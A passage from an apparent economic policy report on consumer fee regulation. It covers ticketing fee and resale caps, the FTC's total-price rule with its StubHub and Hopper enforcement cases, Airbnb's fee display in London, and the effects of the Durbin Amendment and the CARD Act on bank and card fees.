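Two other tests help show how far the result extends. In 2012, StubHub showed full prices for 33 randomly chosen Major League Soccer matches out of 99, instead of adding fees at checkout as it normally did. Customers were about 12% less likely to buy tickets for those matches, though the estimate is imprecise and some fans may have switched to a match that looked cheaper. By contrast, in a German cinema chain's test of more than 34,000 customers, discussed by Blake and colleagues, hiding the surcharge for 3D films until checkout led more people to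 start a purchase and more to abandon it, and the two effects cancelled out. A cinema customer choosing between a 2D and a 3D film can easily start again, while a StubHub customer has to compare hundreds of seats and work out the fee for each.

StubHub was under no price cap during these tests. The FTC's 2025 fee rule requires American ticket sellers to show the total price, including fees, from the start, but it does not limit the size of the fees.

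### The 15% cap in the Live Nation settlement

The Justice Department and a large group of states sued Live Nation and Ticketmaster in 2024 to separate them. On 9 March 2026, a week into the trial, the department settled. Live Nation would keep Ticketmaster, accept eight more years of federal oversight, and limit ticketing fees at its amphitheatres to 15%. Axios' *How much you'd save on concerts with the Live Nation settlement* (2026) describes the cap as 15% of face value, so a $100 ticket could carry a fee of up to $15. Live Nation would also let outside promoters sell up to half the tickets for their amphitheatre shows through other platforms, and would pay $5 million for each violation.

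Summaries of the settlement differ on which amphitheatres the cap covers. Bloomberg Government's *Live Nation’s DOJ Settlement Is Good Deal for States, Consumers* refers to those Live Nation controls, while Houghton refers to those it owns. The difference matters because a company can lease and run a venue without owning it.

The cap is not yet a court order, because the Tunney Act requires a federal judge to find that a government antitrust settlement is in the public interest before entering it as a judgment. The public could comment until 4 September 2026. As of 24 November, Judge Arun Subramanian had not ruled, though Houghton reported that a decision could come within weeks. Thirty-three states and Washington DC refused the deal, continued the trial and won the April verdict. They plan to ask the same judge to break up the company at a hearing that could begin in February 2027.

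Even if the judge approves it, the cap will cover only ticket fees at Live Nation's amphitheatres. At arenas and other venues, Ticketmaster could still charge the $45 in AEG's example. Houghton describes the cap as a limit on "primary" fees, which would leave resale fees uncapped. NIVA, the trade association of independent American venues, adds in *The Public Now Has 60 Days To Tell A Federal Court* (2026) that Live Nation could raise its prices for tickets, drinks, food and parking. The settlement also leaves out festivals.

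AEG's main objection is that Live Nation can raise the face value to make up for the lower fee, because it promotes the shows at its amphitheatres as well as selling the tickets. In a hypothetical example, a ticket has a face value of $80 and a fee of $20, which is 25% of the face value. The cap reduces the fee to $12 and the total to $92. If Live Nation then raises the face value to $86.96, the largest legal fee becomes $13.04, and the fan pays $100 again.

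Who gains from that change depends on the artist's contract. If the artist receives a fixed sum for the night, Live Nation collects the full $20 above the original face value, as before. But if the artist receives 85% of any additional ticket revenue, $5.92 of the $20 goes to the artist and Live Nation keeps $14.08, recovering only about $2 of the $8 it lost to the cap. In that case the cap moves money from Live Nation to the artist, and the fan saves nothing. An artist who wants a low face value might also refuse the increase.

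Parking and drinks may be a better source of revenue for Live Nation than the face value of tickets, because artists ordinarily get no share of them and fans don't see those prices when they compare tickets. But fans can skip the second beer or share a car, and a venue that already charges as much as its customers will pay has little room to raise prices.

AEG and NIVA both have commercial reasons to oppose the settlement. ArtistDirect's *AEG and Promoter Louis Messina Urge Judge to Reject DOJ Settlement* (2026) reports that Dan Wall, a Live Nation executive, said the objections from AEG and SeatGeek, another ticketing rival, served those companies' own interests and misrepresented parts of the deal. Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner* reports the Justice Department's defence that the settlement would free artists and venues much faster than any remedy the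 states could win. The department has a point about speed, because Live Nation plans to appeal against the states' verdict, which could delay a break-up into 2028.

AEG also says that average ticketing fees are about 12.5% in Britain and 10% in France, where several companies can sell tickets for the same event. If those figures are right, competition can bring fees below the American cap without a legal limit. The figures don't show that total prices are lower there, since organisers could be charging higher face values.

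### Caps on resale prices

A resale cap is meant to stop brokers from collecting the difference between a ticket's face value and what fans will pay. In November 2025 the British government announced that it would ban the resale of tickets for more than their original cost, including the unavoidable fees the first buyer paid. It also planned to cap resale platforms' service fees, so that these could not undermine the price limit, and to make the platforms legally responsible for enforcing the limit. In April 2026 the *Standard* newspaper reported fears of a delay, and in August Shearer still described the United Kingdom as considering a ban.

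Without a limit on fees, a platform and a broker could evade a limit on resale prices. Suppose the law forbids anyone to resell a £50 ticket for more than £50, but a fan would pay £90. The platform could list the ticket at £50, add a £40 service fee and give the broker £20 of that fee as a bonus for listing. The resale price would be legal, but the fan would still pay £90. If the law also limited the fee to 10%, the platform could charge at most £55, and a broker who had paid £50 for the ticket would have almost nothing to gain.

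Shearer lists Ireland, France, Italy, Belgium, Japan and Brazil among the countries that ban resale above face value, and says Ontario recently did the same. In the United States, Rhode Island limits both resale prices and platform fees, and Maine limits platform fees to 10%. Vermont capped resale at 10% above face value in May 2026, and the Washington DC council passed the same limit in July. Complete Music Update (2026) reports that the Washington law also bans speculative listings, in which a broker advertises a ticket it does not yet have, and requires commercial resellers to register with the city. Massachusetts is also considering a 10% limit.

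Shearer's proposal would ban resale above face value and cap platforms' processing fees at 10%. It would make the platform as well as the broker liable for any sale above the limit. This should make evasion harder, because a regulator can watch a few large platforms more easily than thousands of brokers. Shearer argues that the FTC and many states could introduce both rules under their existing powers against unfair practices.

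The $11 billion in the title is the sum of two estimates: the $4.5 billion a year that resale adds to ticket prices, after subtracting the bargains, and $6.8 billion in excess fees, which is half of all the processing fees Americans pay. If "excess" means everything above 10%, fees must average about 20% of the ticket price. Fans would save the full amount only if face values stayed the same. Some organisers would probably raise them, especially those who had kept them low only because they underestimated demand.

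### The economic case for free resale

Economists who defend resale argue that it moves tickets to the people who value them most. Suppose one fan buys a ticket for $60 but would have paid up to $80, while another who missed the sale would pay up to $200. If the first sells to the second for $150, both are better off. Under a resale cap of $60, the first fan has no reason to sell and uses the ticket, so the seat goes to the fan who values it less.

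Shearer replies that willingness to pay depends on wealth. The second fan may offer $200 because that is a small sum to them, and an artist who set the price at $60 may have wanted to reach people who can't easily spend $200. Resale then undoes the artist's choice. This is a reasonable objection to treating the highest bidder as the keenest fan, but it doesn't apply to every sale. Some people with modest incomes would gladly save up for one concert, and a resale price cap takes away their chance to buy a ticket after the first sale ends.

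A second defence of high resale prices is that high prices normally encourage more supply. Shearer replies that the broker collects the increase, so the artist and the venue have no reason to put on more shows. This is mostly right, although organisers can learn from resale prices that they could have filled a second night. Brokers can also help organisers by buying early and taking the loss if demand is weak. The $414 million a year in tickets sold below face value gives some idea of that risk, but it is small compared with the premiums brokers collect on other tickets.

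Most of the $4.5 billion is a transfer from fans to brokers and platforms. The waste Cheung described is only the part people spend competing for it, on bulk-buying software, staff and a second set of platform fees. A resale cap reduces that spending because it makes underpriced tickets less profitable to brokers. Fans still have to compete for those tickets by queuing online, entering lotteries or joining fan clubs, and some would rather have paid a higher price.

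A cap may also drive sales to places where it is hard to enforce. Defenders of resale warn that buyers would turn to Facebook Marketplace or Craigslist and encounter more counterfeit tickets. Shearer thinks this risk is small because digital tickets are becoming harder to forge and banks can refund buyers who are cheated. Those protections do less to prevent cash sales of genuine tickets above the cap. Neither the buyer nor the seller has a reason to report such a sale, and it doesn't involve the platform that would be liable under Shearer's proposal.

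Organisers could restrict resale without a new law by printing the buyer's name on each ticket and allowing returns only at face value. Artists who object to resale could then prevent it, while others could still allow it. A ticketing company that also earns fees from resale has little reason to offer artists this option, and a venue with an exclusive contract can't easily switch to another company. The case for a legal cap is therefore stronger where one company handles both the first sale and the resale than where artists can choose among several ticket sellers.

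## Laws that require the total price up front

A *total-price rule* requires the first price a seller shows to include every mandatory charge, but doesn't cap that price. It targets *drip pricing*, the practice of showing a low price first and adding mandatory charges later in the purchase. Campaigners often call these charges *junk fees*, a loose label for mandatory charges that sellers hide or misdescribe, or that give the customer little in return. California has had a broad total-price rule since July 2024, and the United States has had a narrower federal one since May 2025. The best evidence on how sellers respond comes from Europe, where Airbnb began showing full prices in 2019.

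### What the FTC rule requires

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees* (2025) covers live-event tickets and short-term lodging. The agency announced the rule in December 2024 and began to enforce it on 12 May 2025. It defines the total price as the most a customer must pay, including mandatory extras. A business that shows any price must show the total price clearly and more prominently than any other pricing information.

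The business may exclude taxes and other government charges, shipping, and optional extras from the total price. Before the customer agrees to pay, it must disclose the amount and purpose of each excluded charge. It must also show the final amount at least as prominently as the total price.

The FTC's *Rule on Unfair or Deceptive Fees Frequently Asked Questions*, which gives the staff's view and doesn't bind the agency, uses the example of a resort that charges $199 a night plus a mandatory resort fee of $39 a day. The resort has to advertise $238, and may also list the two parts as long as the total stands out. If taxes add another $30 (an invented figure), the resort can still advertise $238, but it must show the guest $268 before the guest pays.

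The total that a seller must show depends on which charges count as mandatory. FTC staff count any charge that buyers can't reasonably avoid, such as a card surcharge on a website that offers no free way to pay. The same surcharge is optional at a box office that also takes cash. A charge for hotel towels is mandatory because guests expect towels to come with a room. A charge that the seller adds by default, such as with a pre-ticked box, is also mandatory, even if the seller removes it for customers who complain.

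The rule separately bans misrepresenting a fee's nature, purpose, amount or refundability, even when the total is correct. A hotel breaks it by charging an "environmental fee" that doesn't fund anything environmental. So does a ticket seller that includes some of its own profit in a line called "taxes and fees". Staff also tell businesses to avoid vague names such as "convenience fee" and "processing fee".

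The rule doesn't cap prices or fees, and it doesn't ban any type of fee. Sellers may still change their prices with demand, so the resort could advertise $300 the next day. It could also drop the resort fee and charge $238 for the room.

### Defining a price and limiting it

The earlier monopolist example shows what such a rule can achieve without a cap. Buyers only half noticed the fee, so they paid 65 but decided as if the price were 57.50.

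Under a total-price rule, the seller has to post the full price of 65. It has no reason to lower that price, because 65 is also the most profitable price when buyers notice the whole amount. Sales fall from 42.5 units to 35, and everyone who still buys pays the same as before. The rule helps the buyers of the other 7.5 units, who had been paying 65 for something worth only 57.50 to 65 to them. Consumer surplus rises by about 28, from 584 to 612.5. A cap of 50 on the total price would raise it by a further 637.5 if quality stayed the same.

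A total-price rule also makes a cap harder to evade. If the cap applies to the total price, the seller can't get around it by adding a fee and has to cut quality instead.

The example has only one seller, so it leaves out the gain from easier comparison. FTC economists concluded in 2017 that separate resort fees make hotels harder to compare, because guests have to click through more pages to find each fee and then remember two numbers instead of one. Showing total prices may therefore lower prices when several hotels compete for the same guests.

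### Why the federal rule covers two industries

In November 2023 the FTC proposed a rule for the whole economy. It received more than 60,800 comments, most of them supportive. Over 57,400 came from organised mass mailings, so the total is a poor measure of public opinion. About 4,650 restaurant owners wrote that the proposal was unworkable for their industry, and about 3,800 people in the rental housing business wrote that landlords could not predict every mandatory fee a tenant might face during a lease.

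The FTC kept its finding that hidden and misleading fees were common across the economy, but applied the final rule only to tickets and short-term lodging. It explained that it had first examined drip pricing in these two industries. Most of their customers also buy online, where comparing total prices can mean clicking through several pages for each offer. The total price is especially important because two sellers may offer identical tickets or nearly identical rooms.

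These are good reasons to start with tickets and hotels, but they would also apply to car rental, which drew complaints about hidden fees too. The FTC described the narrower scope as discretionary and left open covering other industries later. It did not answer the restaurants' and landlords' detailed objections, because the final rule no longer covered either group.

In other industries, the FTC can still sue under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices. The agency considers the conduct covered by the rule already illegal under that ban. The rule makes it easier to get money from violators, including civil penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, as the FTC noted when it announced its first warning letter to StubHub.

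### Enforcement against StubHub and Hopper

StubHub, whose 2015 experiment had shown how much revenue it could gain by showing fees late in the purchase, was among the first companies accused of breaking the rule. According to the FTC, the first two prices a visitor saw on the site often left out mandatory fees, and a third page listed the fees without giving a total. FTC staff sent StubHub a warning letter on 14 May 2025, two days after the rule took effect and just before the National Football League released its schedule. StubHub had fixed the problem by 15 May. In April 2026 it agreed to pay $10 million in refunds to people who had bought tickets from 12 to 14 May 2025.

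The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had voted against the rule as a commissioner. Ferguson (2026), in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, alleges that StubHub delayed compliance because it expected exceptionally heavy traffic after the schedule release, and its executives decided that the advantage of showing lower prices outweighed the risk of getting caught. StubHub settled, so no court tested that account, but it is plausible because StubHub had been at a disadvantage when it showed full prices and its rivals did not. An industry-wide rule removes that disadvantage once every company complies, but until then the last company to comply appears to have the lowest prices.

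The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) against Hopper, a travel-booking app, concerns fees that were nominally optional. It alleges that Hopper charged a mandatory $5 service fee per booking until late 2018, when it tested replacing the fee with a "Tip". The share of customers who paid the tip depended on how the app presented it.

| Presentation of the tip | Customers who paid |
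|---|---|
| Below the visible part of the screen, already selected | 75% |
| On the visible screen, already selected | 25% |
| On the visible screen, not selected | 15% |
| Below the visible part of the screen, not selected | 8% |

The FTC says the test also showed that replacing the mandatory fee with a hidden, preselected tip would double "conversion rates". If that means twice as many completed bookings, 100 bookings with $500 in fees would become 200 bookings with 150 tips, worth $750. Hopper adopted the hidden tip, according to the complaint. This was more than six years before the fee rule took effect, so Hopper was not responding to the rule. But the test shows that a nominally optional charge can earn more than a mandatory one.

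Hopper's paid customer service, VIP Support, followed the same pattern. In a 2023 test, 36.6% of airline customers bought it when it was hidden and already selected, compared with 1.8% when they could see it and had to select it themselves. VIP Support brought in about $30 million in 2022, and tips brought in about $8 million.

In 2023 Hopper moved the tip to a screen that appeared after the customer had swiped to book. It offered $1, $5 or $9, with a small "X" in the corner but no button to decline. Hotel customers still saw such a screen in September 2025, and the complaint's only count under the fee rule concerns that screen. The FTC brought the other five counts under its general powers. The rule doesn't cover flights or car rentals, and much of the alleged conduct came before it. Hopper agreed to a $35 million settlement that pays for refunds and includes no civil penalty, according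 to the law firm Covington.

### California's broader law

California's SB 478 took effect on 1 July 2024 and covers most goods and services that people buy for personal use, including tickets, hotels and food delivery. Like the federal rule, it lets sellers leave taxes, shipping and optional extras out of the advertised price. The California Attorney General's Office calls it "a transparency law – not a price control law" in *SB 478*. A business should wait to show a price until it knows what it will charge.

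The federal rule covers fewer industries but protects business customers as well as individuals. It also leaves stricter state laws in place, so a California hotel has to comply with both.

A later law, SB 1524, created an exemption from SB 478 that lets restaurants, bars and some other food sellers keep a mandatory fee separate from the listed price if they display it clearly wherever they show prices. A menu can list a main course at $25 and state that the restaurant adds an 18% service charge, leaving the diner to work out that the dish costs $29.50 before tax. The FTC calls this *partitioned pricing*, meaning that the seller shows the parts of a price but not the total. It is less deceptive than a charge that first appears on the bill, but a diner comparing two restaurants still has to do the arithmetic for both.

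### How Airbnb hosts responded in London

The FTC expected sellers to rework their prices under its rule, and estimated that this would take an American home-share host time worth $30 to $91. A earlier change at Airbnb came close to testing how hosts would respond. Each host sets a nightly price and may add a cleaning fee for the whole stay, which guests used to discover only after choosing a listing. In July 2018 the European Commission demanded that Airbnb show full prices. From January 2019, people searching from an internet address in the EU saw a nightly price that included all fees, while people searching from the United States still saw the nightly price alone, even for the same London flat.

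In *Transparency of Add-On Fees on Peer-to-Peer Platforms*, Tran, Madio and colleagues (2024) used this difference to study about a million monthly records of London listings from 2018 and 2019, when EU rules still applied in Britain. The average listing was priced at £155 a night, with a £34 cleaning fee. About 27% of the records had no cleaning fee, and almost every host either always charged one or never did.

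The researchers couldn't see where a guest had searched from, so they estimated each listing's exposure to the new display by counting how many earlier reviewers of homes within a kilometre lived in the EU. They then compared cleaning fees at listings with above-median and below-median exposure before and after January 2019. If the new display affected these fees, the two groups' fees should have begun to diverge around that date. This method probably understates the full effect, since hosts in both groups had some European guests.

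Cleaning fees rose in both groups, but by about 65p less (roughly 2% of the average fee) where more of the guests came from the EU. A second comparison, between London and New York, showed a relative fall of £1.20 to £1.40, or about 4%. It is less reliable because fees in the two cities may already have been diverging in early 2018. *Cleanin' It Up* (Tran, Madio and colleagues, 2026) also reports that "Superhosts", whom Airbnb recognises as experienced and highly rated, cut their fees by about £1. So hosts did reduce the fee once guests could see it, but only slightly.

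Nightly prices changed more, and mostly for other hosts. Suppose one host charges £100 a night with no cleaning fee, while a neighbour charges £95 a night plus £40 for cleaning. On a four-night stay, the neighbour's flat costs £105 a night. The new display makes the first host look £5 a night cheaper than the neighbour, instead of £5 more expensive. Tran and colleagues calculated this change in relative price for every listing. The quarter of listings that gained most from the new display raised their nightly prices by about £8, or 6%, compared with the rest. Similar listings in New York, where hosts still saw prices without fees, showed no such rise.

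Tran and colleagues infer that some hosts had overlooked their competitors' fees, as guests do, and raised their prices when they saw the true totals. Two findings count against the other explanation, that guests caused the increase by switching to listings that now looked cheap. Superhosts did not raise their prices, as they should have if guests had switched, and bookings did not rise at the listings that gained most.

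Asking prices don't show what guests paid, so the study also looked at completed bookings. The table gives the change for each group of listings relative to those with low EU exposure and little or no gain in apparent value. The figures for listings with both higher EU exposure and a larger gain are sums of the study's estimates.

| Listings | Share of records | Nightly price paid | Cleaning fee paid | Bookings |
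|---|---|---|---|---|
| High EU exposure only | 39% | −£1.76 | −£0.74 | +2.3 |
| Looked cheaper under the new display only | 15% | +£3.99 | −£0.04 | −0.5 |
| Both | 10% | +£0.31 | −£0.21 | +0.2 |

The bookings column probably counts nights per month rather than stays, because it averages about 12 and a typical stay lasted nearly six nights. Bookings fell in the comparison group, so the +2.3 means a smaller fall rather than growth.

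Hosts with many European guests charged less for both cleaning and the nightly stay. The price increases came from hosts who had looked expensive only because others hid part of the price. UNLV, where one of the researchers works, summarises the result as higher rates and fewer bookings in some cases.

For a typical stay of 5.7 nights, costing about £680, the first group's guests paid about £11 less and the second group's about £23 more. Weighted by the number of records in each group, the average saving was less than £1. This rough calculation assumes that the comparison group's prices did not respond to the new display, although those hosts competed with the others for guests. Still, it gives little reason to expect a total-price rule to make stays much cheaper on average. Guests could compare listings more accurately, and some hosts who had been undercharging stopped doing so.

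### What sellers can still change

A total-price rule gives sellers a reason to turn mandatory charges into optional ones. A hotel that includes breakfast in a $238 rate could advertise $225 and sell breakfast for $18. The new price is accurate, and guests who skip breakfast save $13, but those who buy it pay $5 more. This differs from Hopper's tip because guests have to opt in to breakfast and know what they are buying.

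Refund terms can also change without affecting the total price. The Hopper complaint alleges that customers who cancelled a booking within the free cancellation period often did not get their tip or VIP Support fee back unless they specifically asked for it. The FTC rule forbids sellers from misstating whether a fee is refundable, but doesn't require refunds. A hotel could keep its advertised price and shorten the free cancellation period from seven days to one.

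A seller that openly offers less for the same price also breaks no total-price rule, though the FTC can act against misleading descriptions of what it sells. Hopper, for example, sold a product called Price Freeze, which let a customer hold a fare for several days. At first the payment counted towards the ticket. In March 2022 Hopper began keeping it as a separate fee on flights, but the FTC alleges that some advertisements continued to call it a deposit. Hopper's own research found that 62% of customers did not realise the protection against price rises had a limit.

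Short-term rental hosts can also lower the total price by giving guests work to do. For example, a host might drop a $60 cleaning fee and ask guests to wash the sheets and take out the rubbish. A later California law requires hosts to disclose such chores. This helps guests compare listings, but they still have to decide for themselves how much an hour of cleaning is worth.

Elliott (2026), in *Resort fees have been "dead" for a year. Did anyone notice?*, reports that some guests still find resort fees on their hotel bills after the federal rule. A fee on the bill doesn't prove a violation, since the hotel may itemise it if the advertised price already included it.

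The largest gap is in the industries the federal rule leaves out. In November 2026 the FTC (2026) and four states accused Progress Residential, the country's largest manager of single-family rental homes, of advertising monthly rents below what tenants paid. The agency has also sent warning letters about total prices to 97 car dealerships and 13 makers of property-management software, according to Hudson Cook's *FTC Announces 10 Million Settlement With Ticket Sale Website*. Early in 2026 the FTC took the first formal step towards a separate rule on rental housing fees. Arnold & Porter's *FTC Prioritizes Hidden Fees in Housing Rental Markets Amidst Broader State Scrutiny* (2026) notes that such a rule would let the agency seek civil penalties from landlords who hide fees.

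## Card fee caps that shifted costs and card fee caps that did not

The CARD Act of 2009 restricted the penalty fees that US credit card companies charge their customers. The Durbin Amendment, part of the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of 2010, capped the fees that large banks collect from shops when customers pay by debit card. Banks recovered part of the lost debit revenue by charging more for checking accounts. Economists looked for a similar response to the CARD Act and found none, although many of the same banks were subject to both laws.

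### The debit fee and the $10 billion threshold

When a shopper pays by debit card, the shop pays an *interchange fee* to the bank that issued the card. The fee covers the bank's cost of handling the payment, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Debit Interchange Fees* (2016) explains, but before the cap it averaged about 44 cents per purchase and also brought in large profits. Since October 2011, a Federal Reserve rule has limited the fee to 21 cents plus a small percentage of the purchase and an adjustment for fraud prevention, according to the law firm Orrick (2025). The limit on a $40 purchase is about 24 cents.

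Banks with assets of $10 billion or less are exempt, so researchers can use them as a comparison group. Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech (2014), in *Bank Profitability and Debit Card Interchange Regulation*, compared the change at capped banks with the change at exempt ones, much as Sullivan compared areas with and without commission caps. This removes the effect of anything that hit all banks equally, such as the very low interest rates of those years, which made customers' deposits less valuable to banks.

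The cap reduced revenue where it applied. Mauricio's preliminary analysis of New England banks in *The Durbin Amendment and First District Banks* found that interchange revenue fell at large banks but did not change significantly at small ones.

### What happened to free accounts

Before the cap, shops indirectly paid for many free accounts. A customer who made 25 purchases a month of $40 each earned the bank about $11 in interchange fees. Under the cap, the same purchases earn it about $6. In September 2011 Bank of America announced that it would charge customers $5 a month for using their debit cards. Customers protested, and the bank dropped the plan about five weeks later.

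Banks had more success with charges that customers notice less. Manuszak and Wozniak (2017), in *The Impact of Price Controls in Two-sided Markets*, studied detailed account prices and found that capped banks offered fewer free accounts, raised monthly fees and required higher minimum balances. Customers who keep the minimum balance pay no monthly fee, so raising the minimum from $1,000 to $1,250 adds a charge only for those whose balance is in between. ICLE, a research group critical of the cap, points out that economic theory predicts this pattern, because a bank that sets several prices on one account will put most of the increase on those that affect customers' decisions least.

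Working versions of *Price Regulation in Two-Sided Markets* (Mukharlyamov and Sarin, 2019) found that the cap reduced the share of basic accounts without a monthly fee from about 60% to between 20% and 28%. The average monthly fee rose by about $3, and the balance needed to avoid it rose by between a fifth and a quarter. Customers with low balances paid most of the increase because they were the least likely to meet the new minimum.

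These figures are harder to interpret because other rules changed around the same time as the cap. In 2010 a separate federal rule stopped banks from charging overdraft fees on most card payments unless the customer had agreed in advance, and Dodd-Frank brought many other changes for large banks. If capped banks lost more overdraft revenue than exempt banks, some of the increase in their account fees would have happened without the Durbin Amendment.

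### How much of the loss banks recovered

The share recovered is the extra revenue from account holders divided by the interchange revenue lost. An early version of Mukharlyamov and Sarin's *The Impact of the Durbin Amendment on Banks, Merchants, and Consumers* put the loss at $6.5 billion a year. The published version says banks recovered "a significant portion" of the loss by charging for products that had been free, and working versions put that portion at a little over 40%. On those figures, account holders paid roughly $2.7 billion more a year.

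Kay and colleagues reached a higher figure in their published article, *Competition and complementarities in retail banking* (2018), concluding that capped banks made up nearly all of the lost interchange income through higher fees on deposit accounts. Market participants had also expected banks to close branches and lay off staff, but a bank that recovers most of its loss from fees has less reason to do either.

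The two estimates may differ partly because the studies measure fees differently. Mukharlyamov and Sarin's figures on account terms show the fees a bank advertises, while a bank's financial accounts record the fees it collected. Customers can avoid an advertised monthly fee by keeping a higher balance or switching banks, and a bank's total deposit fees include overdraft charges and other items unrelated to the monthly fee.

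Manuszak and Wozniak find that exempt banks also raised their fees in response to increases at large competitors. Suppose a capped bank loses $100 million in interchange revenue and collects $60 million more in account fees, while fees at comparable exempt banks rise by the equivalent of $20 million. Subtracting the exempt banks' increase gives a recovery of 40%. If half of that increase was a response to the cap, the capped bank recovered 50%. Customers of the exempt banks also paid more, though their banks had lost no revenue to the cap.

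Account fees also don't capture every way that banks recovered revenue. Many banks ended their debit card reward programmes after 2011, which saved money without adding to any fee. The evidence therefore suggests that banks recovered at least two fifths of the lost revenue, and possibly much more. DoorDash seems to have recovered only a quarter to a third from diners under the commission caps.

### What shops did with their savings

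Supporters of the Durbin Amendment expected competition to make shops pass on their savings as lower prices. Mukharlyamov and Sarin looked for this in petrol prices, since petrol is a nearly uniform product sold by competing stations, and found little sign of savings for drivers. The saving on each sale is hard to detect because twenty cents on a $40 purchase is half a percent of the price, and petrol prices can move by more than that in a day.

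The shops' savings may also have shrunk. Mukharlyamov and Sarin argue in the 2022 version of their paper that the cap probably sped up the adoption of credit cards, which carry higher interchange fees and were not capped. A bank that earns 24 cents on a debit card purchase and 80 cents on the same purchase by credit card (the second figure is invented) has good reason to promote the credit card. Each purchase that moves from debit to credit then costs the shop 56 cents more, which cancels the savings on almost three debit payments.

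Some shops paid more even on debit cards. Card networks had charged lower fees on small purchases, partly to persuade cafés and vending machine owners to accept cards. After 2011 the networks set a uniform fee at the legal maximum, which raised the fee on a $2 coffee from 8 cents to about 22 cents. The lower fees had probably been worthwhile only because customers who got used to paying by card also made large purchases, on which the networks could charge higher fees before the cap.

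In January 2026, several banking associations told a federal appeals court that merchants had kept the savings, according to Orrick's *Eighth Circuit receives amicus brief from banking trade associations on Regulation II* (2026). The banks have an interest in saying so, but Mukharlyamov and Sarin's evidence supports their claim for the years after 2011. In Europe, where regulators also forced interchange fees down, retail prices seem to have fallen in the long run, almost entirely because merchants passed on lower card costs. American shoppers may therefore have gained later, or gained too little for the American studies to detect.

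### The CARD Act's limits on penalties

Before the CARD Act, a credit card customer who missed a payment date could owe a late fee of nearly $40. A customer who exceeded the credit limit, often unknowingly, could owe a similar over-limit fee. From February 2010, lenders needed a customer's prior consent to charge over-limit fees. From August 2010, late fees could not exceed the minimum payment due and had to be reasonable in relation to the violation, which in practice meant about $25 for a first offence.

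*Regulating Consumer Financial Products* (Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues, 2014) uses records of 160 million card accounts to study the effect of the CARD Act. It compares changes in consumer cards, which the act covered, with changes in small-business cards, which were exempt. The same banks issue both kinds, and both were exposed to the recession.

The fee limits reduced annual borrowing costs by 1.6% of average daily balances, or $32 for a cardholder with an average balance of $2,000. For cardholders with credit scores below 660, who miss more payments, the reduction was more than 5.3%, or more than $106 on the same balance. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the limits saved cardholders $11.9 billion a year nationwide. Drafts from 2013 gave higher totals of $20.8 billion and $12.6 billion.

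Lenders could have recovered this revenue by raising interest rates, lowering credit limits for risky customers or opening fewer accounts. Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that interest charges rose or the volume of credit fell. One of them, Neale Mahoney, told a newspaper that he had expected an offset but changed his mind after seeing the data.

The act also required card statements to show how much interest a customer would save by paying off the balance in 36 months instead of making minimum payments. In the 2013 version, Agarwal and colleagues report that this raised the share of account holders paying the 36-month amount by half a percentage point, from 5.7%, but they found no change in total payments. Limiting the fees saved customers far more than this disclosure did.

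### Salience and competition as an explanation

In the March 2014 version, Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to low salience combined with limited competition. Few people choose a credit card by its late fee, because few expect to pay late, so lenders could charge high penalties without losing customers. In the shrouded-fee market described earlier, competition returns fee income to customers through a lower headline price. If competition among card lenders was too weak to do this, the penalties were extra profit, and capping them reduced that profit without raising the interest rate.

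The argument can be put in a formula. Let *s* be the share of the fee that customers notice when they choose a card. Let ρ (the *pass-through rate*) be the amount by which a lender raises its interest charge when its cost per customer rises by $1. If a law cuts the fee by $1, customers see a card that is *s* dollars cheaper, and the lender can raise the interest charge by *s* without losing anyone. The remaining 1 − *s* is a loss that customers never noticed paying, and the lender treats it like any other cost increase and passes on a share ρ. The total offset is

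*s* + (1 − *s*)ρ.

If customers notice the whole fee, the offset is complete. It is also complete under perfect competition with constant costs, where ρ is 1, no matter how few customers notice the fee. The offset is near zero only if both *s* and ρ are near zero. For the single seller in the earlier worked example, whose demand curve is a straight line, ρ is one half. A lender in that position would raise interest charges by half of the lost fee income even if no customer had noticed the fee.

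Low salience alone therefore can't explain an offset of zero. Interest charges must also respond very little to a lender's costs. The economist Lawrence Ausubel offered some support for this in 1991, when he showed that American card rates had barely moved during the 1980s while banks' borrowing costs changed a great deal. The comparison is weaker now because most cards have rates that move automatically with the central bank's rate.

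The same formula applies to the Durbin Amendment. Account holders don't pay the interchange fee, so for them *s* is zero and the offset is ρ. Estimates of the recovery then imply that ρ for current accounts is between 0.4 and nearly 1. Customers overlooked both the interchange fee and the late fee, so salience can't explain the difference between the two laws, and competition is the better candidate. Banks had competed for customers by using the income from shops to offer free current accounts, so they gave account holders less when that income fell.

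### Objections and later evidence

A finding of "no evidence of an offset" does not rule out a small one. If lenders had recovered a fifth of the lost fees, interest charges would have risen by about 0.3% of balances, which is easy to miss when rates are around 15%. Recovering half would have raised them by 0.8% of balances, which would be harder to miss.

Business cards may also be an imperfect comparison. If a bank raised interest equally on its consumer and business cards to help make up for lost consumer fees, comparing the two would show no offset. Comparisons with exempt banks in the debit studies have the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not identify longer-run effects on investment or industry structure. A lender that earns less from a market may develop fewer products for it, but that effect would appear only after their data end.

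A different explanation is that the CARD Act blocked the easiest way to replace lost fee revenue. Besides limiting fees, it stopped lenders from raising interest rates on existing balances, except in a few cases such as a payment more than 60 days late. Banks that lost interchange income faced no such limit on account fees. This can't be the whole reason, because lenders could still charge more on new accounts, but it would have slowed any recovery of the lost revenue.

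Scott Nelson, an economist at the University of Chicago, studied that restriction on rate increases. Lenders could no longer start a customer on a low rate and raise it once the customer looked risky, so they charged customers more similar rates from the start. Rates fell for the riskiest borrowers but rose for others, and for over 30% of the safest subprime borrowers (people with low credit scores) the new rate was more than they were willing to pay. Rates still fell on average, and consumers gained at every level of credit score, which supports the claim that the act saved cardholders money.

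A later attempt to cap late fees produced a response closer to the debit case. In March 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for household finance, issued a rule that would have cut the typical late fee at large lenders from $32 to $8. Synchrony and Bread Financial, which issue many store cards, raised interest rates and added charges for paper statements before the rule was due to begin. A court struck the rule down in April 2025, before it had taken effect. Two companies' announcements, with no comparison group, are weaker evidence than data on 160 million accounts. But both companies relied on late fees more than most lenders do, and the new limit was much tighter than the one in 2010. Lenders did not offset the CARD Act's limits, but that finding may not apply to every lender or to deeper cuts.

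### The debit cap in court

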